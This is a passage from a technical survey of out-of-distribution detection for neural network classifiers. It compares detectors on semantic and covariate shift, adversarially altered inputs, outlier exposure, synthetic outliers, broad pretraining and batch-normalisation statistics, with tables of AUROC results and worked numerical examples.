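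In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate semantic shift by choosing new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes come. Images in both were collected the same way. They removed categories that contain a training class or belong to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They also dropped every category of organism, because the underlying classification of living things is inconsistent. They then spent 26 hours checking the remaining classes and images by hand, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

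The table gives the average AUROCs for five of the nine detectors tested on 13 convolutional networks. The first column compares ordinary ImageNet images with OpenImage-O, an OOD set from another source, and the second compares them with ImageNet-OOD. In the last two columns, the ID images are corrupted photographs or sketches of the training classes.

| Detector | Ordinary images against OpenImage-O | Ordinary images against ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted images against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
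|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.399 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.515 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.263 |

ASH led the softmax baseline by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O, but its lead disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. The best of the nine detectors on ImageNet-OOD scored 0.807, less than one percentage point above the baseline. A worse result appears in the last column, where the nearest-neighbour detector rated a sketch of a training class as less familiar than a photograph of a new class in about 74% of pairs.

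These networks are now old, but Rozumnyi and colleagues collected lookalike images in 2026 and found that detectors still have difficulty detecting subtle semantic shifts when used with a much stronger classifier.

A sketch may differ more from a photograph than one kind of object differs from another, which would make the comparison unfair. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They sorted these renditions and the ImageNet-OOD photographs into 100 groups each by distance from the nearest ImageNet image, as measured by a separate network trained without labels. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. The result depends on that one network's measure of distance, but it makes it less likely that the detectors flag renditions more readily just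 because they are further from ImageNet.

A classifier labeled a photograph of an ostrich correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and three newer detectors rated the photograph more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After researchers zoomed in on it, the classifier was still right, with 98% confidence, but ReAct rated it more familiar than only 61.4% of those images.

The team also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. The detectors rated severely blurred pictures as less familiar than clean ones, and noisy pictures as more familiar, even though the networks had learned nothing that could explain the difference. On ImageNet-OOD, the detectors performed at about chance level. Blur and noise probably affect the ratings because they change the strength of the signals that pass through the layers, whatever the weights are.

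### Grading both shifts

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They object to drawing a sharp line between ID and OOD images, and instead grade each image by how far its content and appearance have shifted. To do this, they take features from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and learn a rotation that puts content in one half of the feature vector and appearance in the other. They trained the rotation on short texts because changing one word turns "a photo of a dog" into "a sketch of a dog".

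An image's semantic shift is the distance between its content half and that of the nearest ImageNet-1K image, and its covariate shift is the same distance for the appearance half. The team sorted ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift, which gives 64 subsets. Since ImageNet-21K contains few unusual styles, they also generated a synthetic set with styles such as papercut.

The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, with each additional level of shift. All the detectors used the same kind of ResNet-50 classifier. GradNorm computes its score from gradients with respect to the last layer's weights.

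| Detector | Semantic, real images | Covariate, real images | Semantic, synthetic images | Covariate, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

On the real images, semantic shift affected most detectors more than changes in appearance did, and a less familiar appearance made OOD images slightly harder to detect. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change in appearance makes the content harder to recognise, while an extreme style can make an image look OOD by itself. On the synthetic images, Mahalanobis distance responded slightly more to appearance than to content.

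Much of the apparent conflict with ImageNet-OOD arises because the two tests compare different things. Long and colleagues count every graded image as OOD, so their figures describe how appearance affects the detection of OOD images. The ImageNet-OOD tests count altered pictures of familiar classes as ID and measure whether detectors confuse them with new classes. A detector that responds strongly to content in the first test can still fail the second, because a moderate response to appearance is enough to make it reject a sketch of a known class. The two scales in the 2024 benchmark also have no common unit, so one level of semantic shift isn't necessarily the same amount of change as one level of covariate shift.

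OpenOOD v1.5 measures how much this confusion reduces detectors' performance. Zhang and colleagues added three sets of images to the ImageNet-1K side of the test: 10,000 corrupted photographs covering 15 types of corruption at five severities, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of the same classes. They left the OOD sets unchanged. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 percentage points. For the maximum softmax probability, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD images.

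MOS, which assigns an image to a broad group of classes and then to a class within that group, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. Training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each training image, also helped some detectors. It raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, which compares features with a stored template for each class, from 0.612 to 0.697, but hardly changed SHE's far-OOD score.

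The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.18% on clean images to 54.35% on the enlarged ID set, so it must have mislabelled at least 45% of the altered images. The benchmark counts an alarm on any altered image as a detector error, even when the alarm would have stopped a wrong answer.

### False alarm or proper warning?

Zhang and colleagues count an alarm on a blurry picture of a dog as a false alarm, because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call it something unknown. If the system refuses to answer whenever the detector raises an alarm, these false alarms also cancel the benefit of training the classifier to handle blur. For example, a driver-assistance system that hands control back to the driver every time it rains isn't much use, even if its network still classifies road signs correctly.

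Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Monitizer*. Their software tunes and compares 19 detectors, and it treats noisy, blurred, rotated and recoloured versions of ID images as OOD inputs that a detector should catch. They give the example of a network trained on traffic signs in Nevada that is later shown a sign in the rain, a European sign or a billboard with an elephant. Nobody has checked how the network behaves in these conditions, so its confidence is no reason to trust it. They require the distortion to be strong enough to turn an ID image into an OOD one, but this requirement doesn't specify how much blur is enough.

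Whether a detector should flag altered images depends largely on how well the network classifies them. If a detector flags 1,000 blurred images and the network would have classified 950 of them correctly, the alarms prevent 50 errors. If the network would have classified only 500 correctly, they prevent 500. The consequences of a false alarm matter too. A hospital may accept 950 unnecessary reviews to avoid 50 wrong diagnoses, but a car that brakes hard 950 times for no reason is dangerous.

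A developer can build this choice into the detector's settings. In an example from Azeem and colleagues, a user asks for the highest possible detection rate on blurry images while still accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. A developer can also judge the detector by whether it catches the network's errors rather than whether it spots unfamiliar inputs. An alarm then counts as correct whenever the network is wrong, whatever the source of the input.

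### Small changes made on purpose

There is less disagreement about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. An alarm is clearly useful when a network confidently labels an image "cat" but a person still sees a dog.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc detectors on deliberately altered images. Two of their four attacks show the pattern most clearly. PGD searches for the alteration that most increases the classifier's error within a strict limit on how much each pixel may change, while DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. On ImageNet, PGD could change each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, and it succeeded on 99.97% of the images. The table gives AUROCs for telling altered images from clean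 ones, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet-1K, PGD | ImageNet-1K, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.638 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.651 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.492 |

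An AUROC of 0.001 means that the energy detector rated almost every altered image as more familiar than almost every clean one. The earlier cat-dog-truck classifier shows how this can happen. These are invented logits for one picture of a dog before and after two kinds of attack:

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 1.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
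| Altered for the largest error | 12.0, 1.0, 0.0 | above 0.999 | −12.00 |
| Altered just enough to change the label | 3.1, 3.0, 0.0 | 0.51 | −3.77 |

The classifier labels both altered pictures "cat". The change that causes a large error also produces a very high cat logit, which indicates a familiar input under both scores. The smallest change leaves the classifier almost evenly split between cat and dog, so the softmax detector flags the picture at a threshold of 0.70. This difference may explain why the simple softmax score was the best of the 16 against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 but useless against PGD on ImageNet.

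Only the two Mahalanobis detectors partly withstood the attacks. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' use of the covariance. The protection varied by attack. On ImageNet, plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.9995 against PGD but only 0.529 against a simpler one-step attack, and it was no better than guessing against DeepFool.

All these attacks targeted only the classifier. Even the 0.9995 result is weak evidence of security, because an attacker who knew about the Mahalanobis detector could look for changes that fool both.

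### Searching for the worst outlier

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) targeted the detectors themselves. They began with detectors for CIFAR-10 that almost perfectly separated its images from photographs of house numbers. Because a fixed test set can hide rare failures, they searched for outliers that each detector would rate as highly familiar, using only the scores it returned. If a detector misses one house number in 10,000, for example, there is a 61% chance that a test set of 5,000 will include none of the images it misses.

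The searches covered four kinds of altered house numbers: small changes to individual pixels, changes of position or shape, changes of colour, and new pictures from a generative model trained on house numbers. The results list 11 strong detectors, though the text gives the number as ten. The table shows AUROCs for five of them, with the worst cases from each search as the OOD set. CSI measures distances between features learned without class labels. ATOM and GOOD are designed to resist small pixel changes.

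| Detector | Ordinary house numbers | Small pixel changes | Position and shape | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |

The searches exposed very different weaknesses in the top four detectors, despite their similar results in the first column. Mahalanobis distance confidently accepted pictures with a pink or cyan tint, even though the team had tuned some of its settings on other pictures from the same OOD set. CSI performed well under changes of colour, position and shape, probably because its training used similar changes. It did much worse on generated faces, with an AUROC of 0.484.

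These figures are for the worst inputs the search could find, so they don't measure how often a detector fails in ordinary use. They matter most where someone has a reason to look for such inputs.

### What the defences cost

ATOM trains a classifier on the outliers it finds hardest, after altering them to be harder still. Small pixel changes, which it was built to withstand, lowered its AUROC only from 0.996 to 0.992, but lowered that of ordinary outlier exposure from 0.997 to 0.566. On generated house numbers, though, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.616 and 0.620. The pixel attack was also fairly weak, because the attacker saw only the detector's scores. Yoon and colleagues expect an attack with full access to the network to be stronger.

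GOOD is trained so that its designers can prove limits on how far small pixel changes can raise the network's confidence. Its AUROC on unaltered house numbers was 0.943, compared with 0.997 for outlier exposure, so the guarantee may weaken ordinary detection. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and moving or reshaping the house numbers reduced GOOD's AUROC to 0.565.

Both defences need extra outlier images for training. Lorenz and colleagues say that robust detectors of this kind need a lot of computation and note that designers have tested them mostly on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They recommend that developers test new defences in stages, ending with attacks adapted to the defence, because attackers have often broken new defences soon after publication.

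Zhang and colleagues point out that adding a detector can also give an attacker a second target. Besides getting the detector to accept an OOD input, an attacker could alter familiar inputs so that the detector rejects them, which would stop the system from working without causing the classifier to make a mistake.

### Failures that don't transfer

If training data alone determined what a detector misses, an outlier that fools one detector should usually fool others built from the same data. Yoon and colleagues tested this by running each detector on the worst cases they had found for the others. These outliers often fooled Mahalanobis distance and NAE, a detector based on reconstruction errors. Failures also transferred fairly well between detectors of similar design, such as GOOD and outlier exposure, which both use a classifier's softmax confidence.

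Failures transferred poorly between strong detectors with different designs. CSI and outlier exposure each detected the other's worst cases. This difference could come partly from their training data rather than their designs, because only outlier exposure trained on additional outlier images.

The PGD results on ImageNet don't have this problem. Energy and Mahalanobis distance used the same ResNet-50, trained on the same images, but energy scored 0.001 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.9995. The features contained enough information to identify the altered images, but the energy score didn't use it. In the Monitizer tests, the detectors also all ran on a single network, trained on handwritten digits, and their rankings changed greatly between types of OOD input. For example, GradNorm was the best at detecting random noise but the worst at detecting inverted colours.

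Poor transfer suggests using two detectors of different designs and raising an alarm when either one does, but this increases false alarms. If each detector falsely flags 5% of familiar images, and their mistakes are independent, the pair falsely flags 9.75%. To bring the total back to 5%, the engineer has to set each detector's threshold so that it falsely flags only about 2.5%, which makes each detector miss more OOD inputs. The transfer test also used outliers found against one detector at a time, so a pair that passes it could still fail against a search aimed at both.

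## Does adding data repair the detector?

The cat-dog network in the earlier example accepted the airplane because nothing in its training required it to measure metal. If an engineer adds airplanes to the training data, labeled as neither cats nor dogs, the network has to start measuring metal. The detector will then flag airplanes, but it will still accept a wooden rocking horse with a dog-length snout. More data helps with whatever the engineer adds, so its value depends on how much it also helps with things she didn't think of.

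### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on a second set of images, the outliers, alongside the labelled ones. Li and colleagues write the loss as

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. E_in averages the cross-entropy ℓ over the labelled images, and ℓ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. The second term averages the same loss over the outliers x′, but its target u gives each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K. This term therefore penalises the network for giving one class more probability than another on an outlier, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

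The airplane that the cat-dog-truck classifier labelled "truck" with a probability of 0.95 has a penalty of 2.55 before weighting. The lowest possible penalty with three classes is log 3, or 1.10, which the network reaches by giving each class a probability of 1/3. Training pushes each logit down in proportion to how far its probability exceeds 1/3, so the truck logit falls and the other two rise. Afterwards the ordinary softmax score is low for airplanes, so the engineer doesn't need a new detector.

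Li and colleagues tested the effect of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. They trained one ResNet-18 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using small photographs from the TIN-597 set as outliers and an α of 0.5. They averaged three runs of each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six semantic-shift sets but didn't help on handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs.

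The same network became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed, which came from two other photograph collections and from CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first, so lower confidence alone can't explain the loss. Training on the outliers must have changed the ranking. One plausible reason is that a foggy picture of a dog resembles the outliers more than a clear one does, and the network has learned to suppress its evidence for "dog" on such pictures.

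Whether outlier exposure helps at all can also depend on the choice of outliers. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi used pictures of cars as outliers for Waterbirds, the dataset in which the background usually matches the label. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC on backgrounds without birds from 0.772 for the softmax baseline to 0.926. On CelebA, where the classes are hair colours, it lowered the AUROC from 0.825 for the baseline to 0.702.

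### A class for everything else

Outlier exposure still leaves the network with only the known classes to choose from. An alternative is to add an "other" class made up of outliers. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "other". They then tested the network on the remaining classes. It correctly put bottles and cans into "other", since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

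Two classes of outliers make a harsh test, because a detector can learn almost nothing about animals from cups and skyscrapers. But Li and colleagues conclude more generally that the examples of "other" have to represent what the system will meet in use. They call this requirement unrealistic in many applications, such as autonomous driving.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tried an extra class for that application. Their networks are object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name the object. They learn to treat everything unlabelled as background, so they may draw no box around a sofa lying in the road, and without a box, an OOD score can't flag the sofa.

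The team asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90, including lamps and printers. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then painted them into real street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a car or other known object. Sometimes it painted another car instead. Labelling that car "other" would train the network to treat cars as unfamiliar, so the team used Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, to check each painted object and draw its box. It found 1,307 repainted cars, and restoring the originals raised the average precision (AP) for cars from 51.0 to 54.7 out of 100. AP is higher when a detector finds more objects, boxes them accurately and draws fewer false boxes.

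The table gives the share of unfamiliar objects that three detectors found in real street photographs. VOS is an older method that samples artificial outliers in feature space.

| Test set | Trained on known classes only | VOS | Painted objects and an extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 17.3% | 64.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% |

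VOS does badly because its artificial outliers teach the network to label boxes but not to place them. On RoadAnomaly, the network trained only on known classes found slightly more objects than the one with the extra class, but it drew 6,772 false boxes while the other drew 1,222. The network with the extra class also drew many false boxes on LostAndFound, 2,565 compared with 1,245 correct ones.

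To check whether the network had merely learned the 90 objects, the team removed the 20 that appear in the test sets and trained it again. The AP of a detector called DINO-DETR fell by at most 1.5 points. The AP of a fine-tuned Grounding DINO fell from 29.2 to 25.6 on LostAndFound, but removing 20 objects that appear in none of the test sets lowered it further, to 25.1. The variety of the outliers seems to matter more than whether they match the objects in the test sets.

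This partly answers Li and colleagues. Road scenes narrow the problem, because nearly everything unfamiliar is an object standing on asphalt, and 90 kinds of outlier cover far more than two. But the network had already seen objects in pretraining that were later removed from the list. DINO-DETR started from weights trained on COCO, a photograph collection that has sheep among its labels, and RoadAnomaly contains flocks of sheep. The test therefore shows that an extra class can generalise beyond its own outliers, but it is weaker evidence about objects the network has never seen.

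AP on known classes fell only slightly, from 40.8 to 38.8, mostly in rare classes that the painting had replaced, such as bicycles. Keeping only a quarter of the painted objects gave nearly the same detection on RoadObstacle (46.4 against 48.7) and lowered AP on known classes by 0.4 points. However, Ilyas and colleagues measured these losses on ordinary street images from the same source as the training set, whereas the large loss on CIFAR-10 appeared when the images had changed.

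### Outliers made from familiar images

Collecting or painting outliers requires someone to imagine them first. Several recent methods derive them from the training images instead.

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) creates outliers near the borders between known classes. It first trains an image encoder to align each picture's features with the CLIP text embedding of its class name. It then changes each feature vector in small steps that make the correct label less likely, and counts the steps until the predicted label switches. The training features that need the fewest steps lie nearest a border. BOOD pushes these features slightly past the border, and a diffusion model turns the results into pictures that serve as outliers.

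With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, BOOD had an average AUROC of 0.974 over five OOD sets, compared with 0.902 for an earlier generator called DreamOOD. The FPR@95 fell from 40.3% to 10.7%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the AUROC rose only from 0.920 to 0.924. BOOD's AUROC on textures there was only 0.854, while ViM, which uses no outliers, reached 0.966. A texture doesn't lie between two kinds of object, so training on border outliers may do little to help the network detect one. BOOD also draws on information from outside the training set, because CLIP and the diffusion model learned from huge collections of other pictures.

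Regmi's method, ASCOOD, works on the pixels. For a training image x, it computes the gradient G of the correct class's logit, which shows how changing each pixel would raise that logit. The outlier is

x′ = x + εG

with ε large enough to wreck the parts of the picture that the gradient emphasises. If these are the parts that define the class, the result is a landbird's forest with a ruined bird in it, on which the network is still very confident. Training then demands equal probabilities for every class. Subtracting the gradient ruins the bird too, but it also lowers the logit, so the network is already unsure and learns less. With car models as the known classes and other car models as OOD, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 0.919 and subtracting it 0.863.

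ASCOOD reached 0.975 on Waterbirds and 0.865 on CelebA, better than outlier exposure on both, and its accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Regmi presents this as detection without external data, but the networks for Waterbirds, CelebA and the car models started from ImageNet weights, so they had already learned from many outside photographs. The CIFAR networks started from scratch. On CIFAR-10, ASCOOD scored 0.983 against 0.928 for outlier exposure, though the OOD sets were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, all fairly easy. On the hardest set for 100-class ImageNet, it barely beat DreamOOD (0.839 against 0.833).

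The method that takes its outliers most strictly from the training set is the one that Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *BootOOD*. It mixes the features of two training images from different classes:

h_mix = λh_i + (1 − λ)h_j

It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The features of each class contract around their mean, and the class means end up equally far from a common centre and equally far from one another. If m is that distance from the centre and C the number of classes, a mixture of two class means lies at a distance r from the centre, where

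r² = m²[1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · C/(C − 1)]

With ten classes and an even mixture, r is two-thirds of m. BootOOD trains the network to keep such mixtures close to the centre and real images far from it, so that distance from the centre indicates how familiar an image is.

BootOOD's gains on near-OOD images were modest. Its AUROC was 0.924 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.907 for a nearest-neighbour detector, and 0.831 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.816 for the largest logit. The length of the feature vector, which the training is meant to shape, was the best score on CIFAR-10 but worse than guessing on CIFAR-100, at 0.431. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own plot, in which familiar images have longer features than unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues used other scores for the larger datasets and say they chose each one using only familiar validation images, but nobody can tell from such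 images which score best separates OOD inputs.

In the cat-dog example, outliers like these don't teach the network to measure metal, so the detector still accepts the airplane. Mixing a cat at (−5, 0.5) with a dog at (5, −0.3) in equal parts gives (0, 0.1), which is an odd snout with an ordinary metal reading. No mixture can be more metallic than the most metallic pet. Regmi's gradient can move outliers beyond the range of the training data, but only along features the network uses. If the network ignores metal, the gradient has no metal component, and ASCOOD produces dogs with absurdly long snouts. Training on these outliers might even make the network less confident about the dog in the wide-angle close-up, which it had labelled correctly.

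Waterbirds poses a similar problem. ASCOOD locates the bird by finding the pixels that matter to the network's prediction, so if the network relied entirely on the water, ASCOOD would select the water instead. The good result on Waterbirds suggests that the network still used the bird's features because of its ImageNet weights.

A real network uses many more than two measurements, and training on artificial outliers changes which ones it keeps. This probably explains why the methods help on benchmarks. They make the network more likely to flag inputs that are unusual in directions it already uses, but it needs another source for directions missing from the training images.

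### Broader pretraining

One source is a larger and more varied collection of images, because a network trained on millions of them has probably learned to measure metal for some other purpose.

Li and colleagues compared 12 networks of increasing size and breadth of training, all with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set. Detection improved with scale, but slowly on ImageNet-OOD. With the softmax score, the FPR@95 fell from 77.4% on a ResNet-50 to 56.2% on DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained without labels. With the largest logit, it fell from 80.4% to 44.8%. Even their oracle, the linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features, had an error (1 minus its AUROC) above 5% on the DINOv2 network.

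Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) are more optimistic in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They left large pretrained networks unchanged and fitted two detectors to the features of familiar examples, without class labels. The simpler detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean, using a single covariance matrix. In principle, it has the same weakness as a single mean for puppies and adult dogs, because the overall mean may lie in an empty space between classes.

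Their other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and looks at the density near each input. If s is the gradient of the log density at a point z and κ measures how sharply the log density curves downward there, the detector computes

T(z) = ‖s‖² / κ

For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, T equals ‖z‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical points and 0 at the centre. Real features don't follow this distribution, so the team records the values of T for in-distribution examples and flags inputs whose T is unusual compared with them.

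Across 59 combinations of network and test, covering images and text, both detectors worked better with larger and better pretrained networks, and the difference between them nearly disappeared. This was apparently because these networks placed unfamiliar inputs so far from familiar ones that a crude measure was enough to tell them apart. The language tests used requests to a virtual assistant and sentences from film reviews. Each detector did better on one of these two tests with BERT, an older language model, but the choice of detector hardly mattered with Qwen3 models of up to four billion parameters.

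The two studies seem to disagree, so their main near-OOD figures are worth setting side by side.

| | Li and colleagues | Barkley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | DINOv3-L, unchanged |
| Familiar images | ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
| OOD images | ImageNet-OOD (637 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) |
| What separates them | Linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features | ReSCOPED, fitted to unlabelled familiar images |
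| Result | Error above 5% | AUROC 0.943, an error of 5.7% |

The errors are about the same size, but one paper calls this a fundamental limit and the other calls it strong performance. The newer result is more impressive in one respect, because it comes from a detector that anyone could use, while the linear classifier had seen OOD examples. But the ten CIFAR-10 classes are everyday things such as cats, ships and trucks, which any broadly trained network represents well. Barkley and colleagues did shrink every image to the same small size first, so the detector couldn't rely on differences in resolution.

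A detector with an AUROC of 0.943 also misses many OOD inputs. If the ID and OOD scores followed bell curves of equal width, its FPR@95 would be about 28%.

Pretraining clearly repairs more than artificial outliers do, but the detectors built on it are still data-centric, and they now use features learned from other people's data. That data has to be relevant, which is probably why the unchanged DINOv2 performed poorly on held-out tissue types.

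### When is a class still unseen?

Part of the improvement may come from pretraining on the test classes. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in detection on ImageNet-OOD among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, though their accuracy on ImageNet-1K hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD consists of pictures from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the images they were supposed to detect as out-of-distribution.

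For vision-language models the problem is more general, because they are trained on images and captions from across the web. A CLIP user supplies the names of the known classes, and the model measures how well an image matches each name. Suppose a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.20 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.12 to "truck". CLIP-style models multiply similarities by a large constant, typically 100, before applying softmax, so "dog" gets a probability of 0.98 and the softmax detector accepts the fox. If the user adds "fox" as a name to reject and its similarity is 0.30, "fox" gets a probability above 0.99.

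No one can list every unexpected object, so the extra class needs a general name. Ilyas and colleagues compared two such names in Grounding DINO, whose text encoder splits "OOD" into two meaningless fragments but places "anomaly" close to "obstacle". Switching from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 21.4 to 26.9 but lowered it on LostAndFound from 27.4 to 25.7. Before any training on outliers, Grounding DINO had an AP of 48.3 on RoadObstacle, almost the same as the 48.7 that DINO-DETR with a ResNet-50 reached after training on painted objects. Training on painted objects raised Grounding DINO's AP to 54.3.

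If a model saw foxes in pretraining, that is no problem for an operator who wants to catch foxes, but it limits what a benchmark score can predict. If the OOD classes are cups, sheep and foxes, a high score shows that a web-trained model can recognise common things that aren't on a list. It is much weaker evidence that the model will detect a new medical device, a fault in a factory's private camera system or a product that appeared after the model's training ended. Testing for that requires classes that are absent from both the list and the pretraining images, and it is very hard to check that a class is absent from a web-sized collection. New or private images are the safest choice, though a new kind of object may still look much like an old one.

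### A base model as the comparison distribution

A density model of familiar data can't tell the rare from the unfamiliar, and a likelihood ratio, p(x)/q(x), needs somebody to supply q, the density of OOD inputs. Broad pretraining offers a candidate. An engineer who fine-tunes a language model on messages to a bank has two models, the base model trained on text of every kind and the tuned one. Each gives a message a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments. She can use the base model as a stand-in for q and compute

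S(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

A low score means that fine-tuning on bank messages did little to make the text more expected. These figures are invented:

| Message | log p, tuned | log p, base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my card?" | −8 | −14 | 6 |
| A long, unusual question about repaying a mortgage | −60 | −70 | 10 |
| "Happy birthday!" | −9 | −6 | −3 |

On its own, the tuned model assigns the birthday greeting almost as high a probability as the card question, and a far higher one than the mortgage question, which is long and full of uncommon words. Subtracting the base model's value removes most of the effect of length and rare words, because they lower both models' probabilities. If one message in ten were OOD and the base model matched the distribution of OOD messages, the greeting would have a 69% chance of being OOD and the card question about 0.03%.

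The base model has presumably read some messages to banks too, but this does less harm than one might expect. If a share ε of its distribution is the familiar kind, so that p_base = (1 − ε)q + εp, then

p / p_base = 1 / (ε + (1 − ε)q/p)

This rises whenever p/q rises, so it caps the scores without changing their order. If one message in a million is familiar, no score can exceed 13.8.

Text unlike either model's training data is a worse problem. Both models give a tiny probability to a machine log in a company's private format, and the difference between the two depends on arbitrary effects of fine-tuning. Near-OOD text is also difficult, because fine-tuning on questions about bank accounts makes questions about insurance more probable too, so these can get a positive score even if the bank sells no insurance. The bank needs a q that describes the out-of-scope messages it will receive, but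 the base model's q describes text in general.

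## Can a detector work from the network alone?

All the repairs in the previous section used more data. Model-centric detectors are meant to work without any, which matters when a network comes without its training set. Begon and Geurts point out that this data may be private, too large to distribute, commercially sensitive or lost.

### Signs of a well-trained network

Training adjusts a network's weights until further changes would hardly reduce the loss. The network then gives the correct class nearly all the probability for most training images. Begon and Geurts expect the same pattern in new images that resemble the training data, and they derive several indicators from it, the simplest of which is the maximum softmax probability.

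Others come from the last layer. If u is the feature vector, w_k the weights for the predicted class k, and b_k a constant, the logit is

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖u‖ cos α + b_k

where α is the angle between u and w_k. A large logit can come from long features or from features that point in the same direction as the weights. Length alone is a poor sign of familiarity, because long features can raise the logits of several classes at once. Suppose the weights for "dog" are (3, 4) and the constant is zero. A dog with features (3, 4) has a logit of 25, while a strange picture with features (9, 0) has a logit of 27, so the logit ranks the strange picture as more familiar. The cosine is 1 for the dog and 0.6 for the strange picture, so the angle ranks them correctly.

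Begon and Geurts also tried a version of the angle that uses only the features with positive weights for the predicted class. Most weights are negative and mainly help rule classes out, so this version keeps only the evidence for the prediction.

### Training statistics inside the network

Their second group of indicators uses batch normalisation, a kind of layer that keeps activations on a steady scale. During training, the layer keeps a running mean μ and variance σ² for each channel, which is one of the maps of activations that a convolutional layer produces. Once training ends, the layer standardises each new activation z with these stored values:

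y = (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Over familiar images, y should average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. One indicator averages y within each channel of a new image, squares the result, and averages the squares across all channels. If a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new image averages 3 there, the standardised average is 2 and the channel contributes 4.

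An engineer can compute this without any dataset, but μ and σ² were estimated from the training data. A standard ResNet-50 stores 53,120 of these statistics, two for each of its 26,560 normalised channels. Together they form a coarse Gaussian monitor that comes with the network but lacks class information and covariances.

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last row is for a linear classifier that combines the indicators and requires both ID and OOD images for training, so it can't be used without data.

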